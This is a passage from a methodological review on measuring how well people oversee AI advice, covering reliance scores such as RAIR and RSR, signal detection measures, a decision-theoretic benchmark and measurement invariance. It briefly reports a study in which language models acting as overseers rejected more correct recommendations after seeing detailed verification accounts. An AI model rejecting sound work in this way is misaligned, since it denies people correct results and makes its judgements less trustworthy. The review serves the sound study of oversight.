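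Neither score means much without the other. A person who never changes their mind has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero. Anyone who accepts advice at random gets two scores that add up to 100%. For example, accepting a random 30% of advice gives a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. Only a total above 100% suggests that a person can tell right advice from wrong.

This affects how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time. Each participant saw 16 reviews, chosen so that half of the advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw the words that had most influenced the model.

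Without explanations, RSR was 71.9% and RAIR 29.6%, so participants adopted 28.1% of the wrong advice and 29.6% of the right advice. They were reluctant to accept any advice and barely distinguished right advice from wrong. This reluctance explains the high RSR, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9% (p = 0.05) and RSR fell to 69.5% (p = 0.54), so the gap between the rates at which participants adopted right and wrong advice grew from 1.5 to 8.4 points. This looks like a modest gain in skill, but the data are too imprecise to rule out that participants simply accepted more advice of every kind. Schemmer and colleagues argue that RSR would then have fallen significantly. However, the reported test implies a 95% interval for the change in RSR of about −10 to +5 points, which includes a fall as large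 as the rise in RAIR.

RAIR and RSR often move in opposite directions. Tsuchiya and Baba found in all their tasks that RAIR was higher when several AI advisors agreed and RSR was higher when they were split. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), 274 people identified birds in photographs with an AI's help. RAIR was higher (50% against 41%) and RSR was lower (73% against 89%) when the advice came with an explanation that combined similar photographs with highlighted features than when it came alone. A person who becomes more willing to accept advice produces this pattern even if their skill at telling good advice from bad stays the same, so separating willingness from skill requires a measure such as d'.

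### What 22 studies found

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for studies published since 2018 and narrowed 729 results to 22 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen reported plain accuracy. Twenty recruited novices, usually crowd workers, and about half the studies acknowledged that their tasks had little to do with participants' expertise or stakes.

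Seven studies of interventions reported a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five reported a negative one, and six found no clear effect. The positive influences included second opinions and cognitive forcing (designs that make people think before they accept an answer). Common types of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty mostly had no effect. The negative influences included difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, which are more conditions of use than interventions.

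These tallies are hard to interpret because the studies used different scores. The training in the table above would count as a success if judged by RSR, as having no effect if judged by RAIR, and as a slight failure if the goal was more agreement. Differences in measurement may therefore explain some of the disagreement about interventions, although the tasks and participants varied too.

### A recent alternative

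Campagner and colleagues object that agreement scores leave out the first answer and that the switch fraction doesn't show whether a change was an improvement. They propose scores for influence, or how much the AI changes people's decisions. Their influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between people's final answers and the AI, minus the chance-corrected agreement between their first answers and the AI.

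They tested it on four medical studies, one of which shows its main limitation, that a high index can accompany bad decisions. Among orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures in X-rays, the less confident had an influence index of 0.46 and the more confident 0.16. Yet the less confident changed their answers for the worse slightly more often than for the better, while most changes by the more confident were improvements. Only seven orthopaedists took part, so the contrast is weak evidence about orthopaedists in general.

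Another of Campagner and colleagues' scores, appropriate influence, is meant to capture quality. It starts from the share of trials on which the person responded well to the advice, which includes adopting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. If the person and the AI were both right from the start, the trial counts only if the person became more confident. If both were wrong and the person's final answer was still wrong, the trial counts only if the person became less confident. Campagner and colleagues then correct this share for chance, so that zero means no better than chance and one means perfect.

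Scores were below zero in three of the four studies, and radiologists reading knee scans scored −0.59. The score's treatment of confidence is a more likely explanation than radiologists handling advice that much worse than chance. The chance model assumes that confidence goes up on half of the trials and down on the other half, with no allowance for staying the same. A radiologist who was sure, was right, and stayed sure when the AI agreed gets no credit. If the person in the worked example handled every disagreement perfectly but never changed their confidence when the AI agreed, they would have responded well on only 34% of trials by this definition.

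The dominance view has also led to odds ratios that compare, for example, how often people give in to wrong advice with how often they resist it. Campagner and colleagues prefer these to RSR partly because they use all trials and so should be more precise. But trials on which the AI confirmed the person's answer contain no information about how that person treats contradictory advice, so adding more of them changes the ratio slightly without making it more informative. Casolin and colleagues chose RAIR and RSR because they are simpler and, in their view, measure the same effects.

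### The selection problem

RAIR and RSR use only the trials where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's advice, and which trials those are depends on how skilled the person is without the AI. Someone who learns more about the subject makes fewer mistakes, and different kinds of mistakes.

Suppose a person answers 100 questions on which the AI is right. Before training, they get 20 easy and 30 hard questions wrong on their own. After training, they get 5 easy and 25 hard ones wrong. Both before and after training, they adopt the AI's advice on 80% of the easy questions they got wrong and 40% of the hard ones.

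| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Advice adopted | RAIR | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 30 | 16 + 12 = 28 | 28/50 = 56% | 78 |
| After training | 5 | 25 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 14/30 = 46.7% | 84 |

RAIR falls by more than nine points, even though the person knows more, handles advice exactly as before and gets six more answers right. An experimenter who looked only at RAIR would conclude that the training had made people too reluctant to accept advice.

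RSR can fall for a similar reason. Suppose the AI is wrong on a set of questions, and a person keeps 90% of their right answers to the easy ones but only 50% of their right answers to the hard ones. Before training, the person gets 40 easy and 10 hard questions right and keeps 41 of those 50 answers, so RSR is 82%. If training adds 20 right answers to hard questions, the person keeps 51 of 70, and RSR drops to 73% because the person gives up right answers to hard questions more easily.

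The bias can also make training look better than it is. If the person adopted advice on 40% of easy errors and 80% of hard ones, the same change in skill would raise RAIR from 64% to 73%. The bias may more often run in this direction, because people are often less sure of themselves on hard questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreement trials and found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, the more able participants had higher RAIR and RSR on the harder photographs. But a question may be hard because the person holds a firm misconception, in which case they may well resist correction.

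When answers are numbers or rankings, the weight people give to advice can also depend on how far it is from their first judgement. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people gave less weight to more distant advice, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed. Training that brings people's first estimates closer to the truth also brings them closer to good advice, so it could change how much weight people give that advice.

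Random assignment does not solve the problem, because it makes the groups comparable before the training, while RAIR sorts trials by answers that people give after the training. The risk is much smaller when the aid appears only with the advice, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, because an explanation cannot change an answer that the person has already given. It can still change people's first answers on later trials if they learn from it. RAIR is therefore safer for comparing two displays of advice than for evaluating a training course.

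A related problem is that people who make more mistakes have more influence on RAIR when it is calculated over all trials. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two participants who each make one mistake that the AI could correct. One rejects the advice and the other accepts it, so RAIR is 50%. If the second person instead makes two such mistakes and accepts the advice both times, RAIR rises to 67%, even though neither person's own rate has changed.

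Casolin and colleagues therefore calculate RAIR for each person and average the results. This gives everyone equal weight, but it can't correct the training example, where the mix of errors changes within one person. It also makes the individual scores very noisy. Their participants saw only 12 photographs each and judged about 60% of them correctly without AI advice, which leaves roughly three trials per person for each score. Some people may have no trials for a score, and Casolin and colleagues assign them a neutral 50%, which pulls the group's average towards that value.

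A better correction is to apply the same mix of easy and hard errors to the adoption rates from before and after training. In the training example, adoption is 80% on easy errors and 40% on hard ones both times, so with the original mix of 20 easy and 30 hard errors, RAIR is 56% both before and after. The difficulty ratings should come from other people who answered without the AI, since the training changes what the participants themselves find difficult. The correction reduces the bias but may not remove it, because the few easy errors that participants still make after a course may be unusually hard to correct.

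### What asking for a first answer changes

Researchers can calculate the agreement fraction and the traditional rates of over-reliance and under-reliance without a participant's first answer, but the switch fraction, accuracy on disagreement trials, RAIR and RSR require an answer given before the participant sees the AI's advice. This requirement largely explains why 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a sequential design.

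The drawback is that giving a first answer may change how people treat the advice. Besides reducing over-reliance, it may lead them to anchor on their own answer, or stay too close to it, and so accept correct advice less often. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that anchoring contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment.

Numerical judgements allow a finer measure of how far people follow advice. The weight of advice is (final − first)/(advice − first), so it is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, and in a statistical model their own first assessment had slightly more influence than the AI's. This result doesn't prove that stating the first assessment made them cling to it, because experts with good reason to trust their own judgement would give it about as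 much weight.

The four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed have the same limitation. All the doctors gave a first answer, so the results cannot show how much of their reluctance to adopt right advice came from being asked for one. Campagner and colleagues call the tendency to reject right advice more often than adopt it self-anchoring bias, and measure it with an odds ratio that equals 1 when both are equally common. The ratio was 6.94 for knee scans, 1.90 for endoscopy, 0.96 for electrocardiograms and 0.20 for X-rays. The X-ray readers adopted most of the right advice that contradicted them, which suggests that giving a first answer doesn't always stop people from changing it.

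To measure the effect of asking, an experimenter would have to assign some people at random to answer first and others to see the advice at once. RAIR and RSR could not compare these groups, because one of them has no first answers. The traditional rates could, and with a third group that never sees the AI, they also give an estimate of the missing hit and false-alarm rates. Solving the two earlier equations gives

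FAR = (over-reliance rate − (1 − pH))/pH

HR = 1 − under-reliance rate/(1 − pH)

Here pH is the accuracy of the group without the AI, measured on the wrong-advice questions for the first equation and on the right-advice questions for the second. In the worked example, an over-reliance rate of 65%, an under-reliance rate of 12% and a pH of 70% yield the original FAR of 50% and HR of 60%. The method works only if questions have two answer options and people don't abandon an answer that the AI confirms. It gives only group averages, so it cannot identify which overseers are good at resisting bad advice.

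## Separating skill from readiness to accept advice

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the participants who saw explanations may have become better at recognising good advice, or just more willing to accept any advice. Signal detection theory, a model of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, has a separate measure for each.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the theory back to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in the nineteenth century that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time. Someone who lifts an 18-gram weight and a 20-gram weight will therefore sometimes think the lighter one is heavier because it felt heavier that time, not because they guessed. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who look for faulty AI output, and Berger and colleagues used it to study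 how people take advice.

### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose that whenever the AI contradicts an overseer, the overseer forms an impression of how convincing the advice is. Right advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice seems more convincing than some right advice. The model represents these impressions as two overlapping bell curves, one for right advice and one for wrong. The overseer accepts any advice that seems more convincing than some threshold.

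Discrimination, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. A negative c means the overseer accepts advice readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to accept it.

Nobody can observe the curves or the threshold, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to calculate both quantities. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the curve for right advice has its centre at d'/2 and the curve for wrong advice at −d'/2, and let both have a standard deviation of 1. HR is then the share of the right-advice curve that lies above c, and FAR is the share of the wrong-advice curve above c. Let z be the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

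z(HR) = d'/2 − c

z(FAR) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d', and adding them gives c:

d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Wixted illustrates the difference with a memory test in which people see old and new faces and say which ones they have seen before. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, so they are right 84% of the time. Another claims to recognise 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, and is right 74% of the time. Both have a d' of about 2.0, so their memories are equally good, but the second person claims to recognise faces on weaker evidence (c = −1 instead of 0).

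Calculating an overseer's skill separately from their readiness to accept advice requires both right and wrong AI answers. If an experimenter plants an error in every answer, an overseer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

The formulas explain why joint accuracy stayed flat in the worked example when the training course also made the person more sceptical.

| | HR | FAR | Joint accuracy | d' | c |
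|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 82.7% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| After training | 54.8% | 30% | 82.7% | 0.65 | 0.20 |

A random piece of right advice would seem more convincing to the person than a random piece of wrong advice 57% of the time before the course and 68% of the time after it. The person got better at telling right advice from wrong, but also went from slightly ready to slightly reluctant to accept advice. The two changes cancelled out, so the person gave as many right answers as before.

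### Where the threshold should be

A higher d' is always better, but the best value of c depends on the task. In a sequential experiment with two answer options and independent errors, the threshold that maximises joint accuracy is

c = (1/d') × ln[pH(1 − pAI) / ((1 − pH)pAI)]

The fraction compares how often wrong advice contradicts the person with how often right advice does. The best c is zero when the person and the AI are equally accurate, and negative when the AI is more accurate.

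For the trained person in the example, the best threshold c is about −2.1. They would then accept 99% of the right advice and 96% of the wrong advice, and be right 90.1% of the time. Someone who copies every AI answer is right 90.0% of the time, so even with the best threshold, this person's skill adds only 0.1 percentage points.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the general rule that the best threshold depends on how harmful each of the two errors is, as well as on how common each state is. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the trained person's best c rises to about +1.5, and they should accept only 12% of the right advice. An experimenter therefore can't call a reluctant overseer biased without first specifying how harmful each error is.

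### Skill gains and shifts in bias

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course on recognising AI-generated images. Because the course used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, participants might simply have learned to call more images fake. However, discrimination (d') rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while response bias (c) moved by only 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated, a shift that chance could explain (p = 0.230). The training therefore seems to have improved discrimination, although it may also have made participants more suspicious.

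In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a shift in bias among language models acting as overseers. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews and a list of requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly verified them. When the reviews did not name the restaurant, accuracy was 80% without such an account and 70% with a detailed one.

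The models still caught nearly every flawed recommendation, but they rejected 60% of correct ones, up from 39%. Chen and colleagues count rejecting a flawed recommendation as a hit, which leaves d' the same but reverses the sign of c. By their figures, d' went from 2.42 to 2.66 and c from −0.94 to −1.59, a strong shift towards rejection. They calculate that, with equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, the added suspicion would do more good than harm only if a missed error were at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

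### Estimates from ten datasets

Berger and colleagues applied the model to people in their ten datasets. On average, people adopted 34% of right advice and rejected 80% of wrong advice. These rates correspond to a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people discriminated weakly between right and wrong advice and were reluctant to accept either.

People's reluctance to accept advice lowered joint accuracy more than their limited skill did, because right advice contradicted them more often than wrong advice did. If d' doubled and c stayed the same, joint accuracy would rise by about 2.4 points. If d' stayed the same and people moved their threshold to where joint accuracy is highest, it would rise by about 3.9 points, but they would then accept 82% of the wrong advice, which would not be better oversight.

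Berger and colleagues found that accepting more advice would have helped a great deal on the hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people. On the book reviews, people and the AI were about equally accurate and c was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have helped. People who did badly alone had more to gain from advice than people who did well, but the two groups did not differ systematically in how they used it.

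The pooled d' may be somewhat too low because Berger and colleagues averaged the rates of all participants in a dataset before calculating it, which understates discrimination when people have different thresholds. For example, Wixted's two people each have a d' of about 2.0, but averaging their rates gives an HR of 91% and a FAR of 33%, and so a d' of 1.78. In a dataset on news headlines, the analysis also counted ChatGPT's unsure replies as wrong advice, although they were not really advice. ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines.

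Berger and colleagues also found no clear pattern of higher d' or lower c in 16 conditions where the AI explained itself. This is weak evidence that explanations don't help, because participants in 15 of these conditions never gave a first answer. Berger and colleagues had to infer the acceptance rates for those conditions by comparing people who had AI assistance with people who had none. If 50% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI on a case and 30% of the assisted group did, the inferred acceptance rate is 20/50, or 40%. When the assisted group disagreed more often than the unaided group, the researchers set the rate to zero.

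That rule counts some chance differences as acceptance, because it ignores the chance differences in the other direction that would offset them. The hotel dataset has about five judgements per review in each group, and people agreed with the AI about half the time. With data like these, advice that influenced nobody would still appear to have an acceptance rate of about 19%. The error affects right and wrong advice alike, so it can hide differences in d'. In three of the hotel conditions, participants also saw an explanation but not the AI's answer, so it is unclear what accepting advice means there.

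### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

Signal detection theory scores each decision against the correct answer. But an overseer who accepts advice that is 95% likely to be right has made a sensible decision even if the advice turns out to be wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for how little the person could know at the time.

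*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this principle. The method treats the final decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, and compares the person's payoff with that of a perfectly rational decision-maker. The payoff can be the share of right answers or any other reward the experimenter sets. The method uses four quantities.

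- The rational baseline is the payoff from always following whichever of the two, person or AI, is better on average.
- The rational benchmark is the payoff of someone who sees each case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right on such a case, and always chooses the better one.
- The benchmark at the observed reliance level is the best possible payoff for someone who accepts the AI's advice on the same share of disagreement trials as the actual person, but chooses those trials perfectly.
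- The behavioural payoff is what the person actually achieved.

Guo and colleagues then divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the observed reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the observed reliance level − behavioural payoff) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little advice, and discrimination loss comes from accepting it on the wrong cases. The denominator is the most that case-by-case judgement could add.

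In the worked example, suppose an attentive person could sort the 340 disagreements into two groups. On 240 routine cases, the AI is right 230 times and the person 10 times. On 100 unusual cases, the AI is right 40 times and the person 60 times. A rational decision-maker would accept the AI's answer on every routine case and reject it on every unusual one, which gives 290 right answers. Adding the 630 cases where both were right from the start brings the total to 920 out of 1,000.

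| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Rational benchmark | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Share of disagreements on which the person accepts | 57.9% | 49.7% |
| Benchmark at that reliance level | 88.1% | 85.5% |
| Joint accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Reliance loss before dividing | 3.9 points | 6.5 points |
| Discrimination loss before dividing | 5.4 points | 2.8 points |

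Divided by the 2 points between baseline and benchmark, the discrimination loss is 2.7 before training and 1.4 after it. The values exceed 1 because the person does worse than the baseline. Like d' and c, the split shows that the person became better at choosing which advice to accept but accepted too little of it.

The method also changes what counts as over-reliance. Before training, the person accepted the AI's answer on 58% of disagreements, while a rational decision-maker would have accepted it on 71%. Guo and colleagues call this under-reliance, though many researchers would call it over-reliance because the person accepted half of the wrong advice that contradicted them. They point out that the conventional definition leads to contradictions, because a team that does worse than the AI alone seems to rely on it too little, even when most of its losses come from accepting wrong advice.

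### Calculating the benchmarks

Guo and colleagues illustrate the six-step calculation with a hypothetical experiment in which 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be rearrested, first alone and then with an AI's advice. That makes 4,000 observations.

1. For each observation, record the case, the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the truth.
2. Calculate the average payoff from always using the first answers and from always using the AI's answers. The larger one is the rational baseline.
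3. For each combination of case features and answers, estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. Choose the better one every time and average the payoffs to get the rational benchmark.
4. Average the payoffs of the final answers to get the behavioural payoff.
5. Rank each participant's trials by the expected advantage of the AI's answer over their own. Accept the AI's answer from the top of the list down until the acceptance rate matches the participant's, and average the payoffs.
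6. Repeat everything on random resamples of the data to see how much the results vary.

The third step is the difficult one. If the cases are texts or detailed profiles, almost every case is unique, so the data contain no others like it from which to estimate a probability. A calculation that treats each case as its own category will just reproduce the correct answers. In the worked example, it would be correct on all 340 disagreements and put the benchmark at 97% instead of 92%.

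Guo and colleagues use this overfitted figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they sort similar cases into a few groups and let the rational decision-maker see only which group each case belongs to. Losing information can't improve a rational decision-maker's decisions, so the result can't exceed the true benchmark, provided the groups are large enough for reliable estimates. They choose the number of groups by checking how well the estimates hold up on data they set aside.

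The bounds can be far apart. If the grouping in the worked example did not separate routine from unusual cases, the lower bound would be 90%, the same as the baseline. The benchmark at the untrained person's reliance level would be 81.6%, below the 82.7% that the person achieved, so the discrimination loss would be negative. A negative loss suggests that people used cues that the grouping left out.

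Overfitting also distorts the split between reliance loss and discrimination loss. At the untrained person's reliance level, the overfitted benchmark is 89.7%, which makes the reliance loss 7.3 points and the discrimination loss 7.0. The true figures are 3.9 and 5.4, so overfitting would make the reliance loss appear to be the larger of the two when it is actually the smaller. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound when they re-analysed three published experiments, though they report that the coarser grouping supported the same conclusions.

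### What can distort d'

The formulas for d' and c assume that the two curves are equally wide. A single pair of rates can't test this, because the model has two unknowns and fits any two rates perfectly. Suppose that a person's impressions of wrong advice have a standard deviation of 1, their impressions of right advice have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the right-advice curve is centred 1 higher. If they put the threshold at the centre of the wrong-advice curve, they accept 75% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong, which gives a d' of 0.67. If they become more cautious and accept 50% of the right advice and 16% of the wrong, d' rises to 1.00, even though their impressions of the advice haven't changed.

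In the worked example, curves with these widths would account for 0.17 of the 0.39 rise in d'. To check, researchers can ask people how confident they are in accepting or rejecting each piece of advice. Each confidence level acts as a separate threshold with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. Wixted recommends the area under this curve for applied work because it does not depend on the shape of the two distributions. He also notes that the problem largely disappears when people choose between a right and a wrong item shown side by side, since plain accuracy is then a fair measure. But most overseers review one output at a time.

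When there are few trials, a person may accept all of the right advice or none of the wrong advice, which makes z infinite. Researchers therefore adjust the rates slightly. A common adjustment adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this adjustment.

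With this adjustment, a perfect record on three right and three wrong pieces of advice gives a d' of 2.3, while a perfect record on 50 of each gives 4.7. Each participant in Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment had roughly three of each. A course that improves people's solo accuracy leaves them with fewer disagreements with right advice, so it can lower the highest d' they can reach.

The adjustment can create apparent skill. In 100 trials of the worked example, right advice contradicts the person 27 times and wrong advice 7 times. Someone who accepts all of this advice has adjusted acceptance rates of 98% for right advice and 94% for wrong advice. This gives a d' of 0.57, more than double the untrained person's true value. Someone who rejects all of it gets −0.57. Neither person distinguishes right advice from wrong, and their d' values differ from zero only because the adjustment changes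 a rate based on 7 trials more than one based on 27.

Chen and colleagues' results also depend on this adjustment. With the detailed account, the models caught all of the roughly 285 flawed recommendations, so the d' of 2.66 reflects the number of trials as well as the models' ability. The same perfect record on 57 trials would have given a d' of about 2.1. The raw rates show that the models rejected more correct work, but the claim that d' stayed level is less secure.

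If many participants have extreme rates, Wixted advises adding trials or changing the difficulty. He also mentions hierarchical models, which can estimate all participants' d' together instead of calculating each one from a handful of trials.

d' also depends on how hard the AI's errors are to spot, because it describes a person's performance on a particular set of advice. Suppose an overseer accepts 60% of right advice, 10% of blatantly wrong advice and 60% of subtly wrong advice. Then d' is 0.64 if half of the AI's errors are subtle, but 0.13 if nine in ten are. An experimenter who compares two AI systems, or uses planted obvious errors in one condition and natural errors in the other, could mistake a difference in the errors for a difference in skill. Mixing obvious and subtle errors also spreads out the curve for wrong advice, which breaks the assumption that the curves for right and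 wrong advice are equally wide.

### Knowing the subject and checking the advice

On a disagreement trial with two answer options, the AI is right exactly when the person is wrong. People who know when their own answer is likely to be wrong can therefore tell correct advice from incorrect advice without evaluating the advice.

Douer and Meyer's version of signal detection theory treats the person and the AI as two detectors, each with evidence about the case. The AI's answer changes how much evidence the person demands before giving a particular answer, but not the evidence they have. For example, someone might switch to the AI's answer whenever their own evidence is within half a standard deviation of the point where they can't decide.

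If this person is right 70% of the time alone, they will adopt 49% of the right advice and 27% of the wrong advice, for a d' of 0.58. If a course in the subject raises their solo accuracy to 85% and they follow the same rule, they will adopt 59% of the right advice and 17% of the wrong advice. Their d' doubles to 1.16, even though they have learned nothing about checking an AI's work.

An overseer's apparent ability to tell right advice from wrong can also come from the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) had 110 people judge which colour of dot was most common in an animation, with help from an AI that showed its answer and its confidence. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence more clearly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. An overseer who accepted advice only when the displayed confidence was high could have a respectable d' without looking at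 the dots.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the claim. Knowing the subject and reading a confidence display are both useful to an overseer. But a claim that people learned to scrutinise AI advice needs evidence that d' rose by more than the change in solo accuracy would predict, with the AI's confidence display held constant. Guo and colleagues' method has the same limitation. They acknowledge that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI or oneself, and that their split does not separate the two.

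### When the two methods disagree

Discrimination loss can fall even when discrimination has not improved. If the untrained person with a d' of 0.25 became much more reluctant to accept advice, so that c rose from −0.13 to 1.0, they would accept 19% of the right advice and 13% of the wrong. Their d' would not change, but their discrimination loss would drop from 5.4 points to 1.3, because someone who rarely accepts advice has few chances to accept it on the wrong cases. A person who always or never accepts advice has no discrimination loss.

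Comparing the person's score with the score expected from accepting advice at random, at the same rate, helps separate skill from readiness to accept advice. The person scores 1.1 points above this baseline when untrained, 2.8 points above it when trained, and only 0.7 points above it when reluctant. By this comparison, training improved the person's choices, but reluctance did not.

The methods also give different results when the AI is much better than the person. Li and Steyvers show that someone whose own answers are no better than chance should always defer to the AI, so being able to tell when it is less reliable doesn't improve accuracy. An aid could then raise d' considerably without raising the rational benchmark above the baseline. Guo and colleagues' denominator would be close to zero, so tiny differences in payoff would appear as huge losses. The increase in d' would still matter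 if the AI's accuracy might fall later or if its errors were unusually harmful.

In other tasks, d' is low because the available information is poor. In the example with routine and unusual cases, even the rational decision-maker accepts 14% of the wrong advice and rejects 15% of the right advice, which gives a d' of 2.1. If the unusual cases were harder to recognise, the best possible d' would be lower. An overseer could then have a low d' but almost no discrimination loss. Training would help little, and a better aid would have to supply new evidence.

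When two groups see the same cases and the same AI, d' measures discrimination more directly than Guo and colleagues' method does, provided that each person has enough disagreement trials and solo accuracy stays the same. Their method is better for estimating how much accuracy or money better decisions could gain, but the result is only as reliable as the estimate of what an ideal overseer could have known.

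## When the same score means different things in different conditions

Suppose overseers catch half of an AI system's errors. A year later, after a training course, they catch half of the errors of the system that replaced it. The course may have taught them nothing, or they may have improved while the errors became harder to spot. We can't tell which happened from the two catch rates alone.

### Equal skill, equal scores

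Such comparisons need measurement invariance, which Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, defined mathematically. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate the definition. Let X be the score, ξ the skill it is meant to measure and g the group or condition. X is invariant if

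F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every score, skill level y and group g

F is the distribution of scores, meaning how likely each score is. The definition requires that equally skilled people have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in skill, and their average scores will then differ too, which is the kind of difference an experimenter hopes to find.

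### Loadings and intercepts

Nobody can observe skill, so researchers can't check the definition directly. Instead, they model how skill produces scores and test whether the model's parameters are the same in every group. For scores on a continuous scale, the usual choice is the factor model:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's score on item i. The loading λᵢ is how much that score rises with each unit of skill. The intercept αᵢ is the expected score for a person with zero skill, where zero usually represents average skill. The term εᵢ is noise.

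A hypothetical test has four items, each measuring the share of one kind of AI error that a person catches: wrong arithmetic, invented sources, ignored instructions and outdated facts. Without an aid, a person of average skill catches 60% of the arithmetic errors, and each unit of skill adds 10 percentage points. An aid can break invariance at three levels.

- Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same underlying skills in each condition. It would fail if the aid linked every claim to its source, so that catching invented sources depended on the patience to click each link while the other items still depended on judgement. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, researchers can't compare scores at all without this level.
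- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. It would fail if the aid recalculated every sum, because skilled and unskilled people would then catch nearly all the arithmetic errors. The loading might drop from 10 points to 2.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal as well. It would fail if the aid highlighted every number and so helped everyone equally. If the intercept for arithmetic errors rose from 60% to 75%, the average over the four items would rise by 3.75 points, although nobody had become more skilled.

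If a measure has metric but not scalar invariance, researchers can still test whether experience predicts skill equally strongly in both conditions. But they can't treat a difference in average scores as a difference in average skill, as most oversight experiments would need to do. *Executive Function and Language Expression in Preschool Children* reports a study that tested children four times. The loadings were comparable over time but the intercepts were not, so the researchers did not interpret changes in average scores as development.

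Meredith also described a stricter level, which requires equal noise as well, and argued that hiring and admissions tests must meet it to be fair. For instance, if an organisation certified every overseer who scored above 80%, more weak candidates would pass a noisier test. Comparing average skill doesn't require this level.

### Items with right and wrong answers

Most oversight trials produce a right or wrong judgement instead of a continuous score. An item scored this way shows differential item functioning if equally skilled people in different groups have different chances of getting it right. A difference in raw catch rates does not show this, because one group may simply be more skilled. Meredith argued that biased items probably reflect latent variables irrelevant to the test's purpose. For example, people who know cricket will more easily catch an error in an AI's summary of a match.

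To separate a person's skill from an item's difficulty, psychologists developed item response theory, a family of models that predict the probability of a right answer from both. The simplest is the Rasch model:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's skill and b is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the person has a 50% chance of being right. The chance rises to 73% if skill is 1 above difficulty and falls to 27% if it is 1 below. The units are log-odds, so an increase of 0.5 in skill multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.65.

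The opening example might look like this:

| | Skill (θ) | Difficulty of the AI's errors (b) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, older AI | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| After training, newer AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The course improved reviewers' skill, but the newer AI no longer makes the easy mistakes, so the catch rate stays the same. The catch rate depends only on θ − b, the reviewers' skill minus the difficulty of the mistakes, and this difference is zero in both conditions. A larger sample would estimate the difference more precisely but would not separate the two changes.

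### Anchor items

Anchor items, which are identical in both conditions, can separate the two changes. The experimenter could save some of the older AI's faulty outputs and mix them in with the other outputs people check in each condition. Suppose there are three of these anchors, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1.

| | Before training, older AI | After training, newer AI | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
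| Easy anchor (b = −1) | 73.1% | 81.8% | 0.5 |
| Medium anchor (b = 0) | 50.0% | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| Hard anchor (b = 1) | 26.9% | 37.8% | 0.5 |
| Current AI's own errors | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

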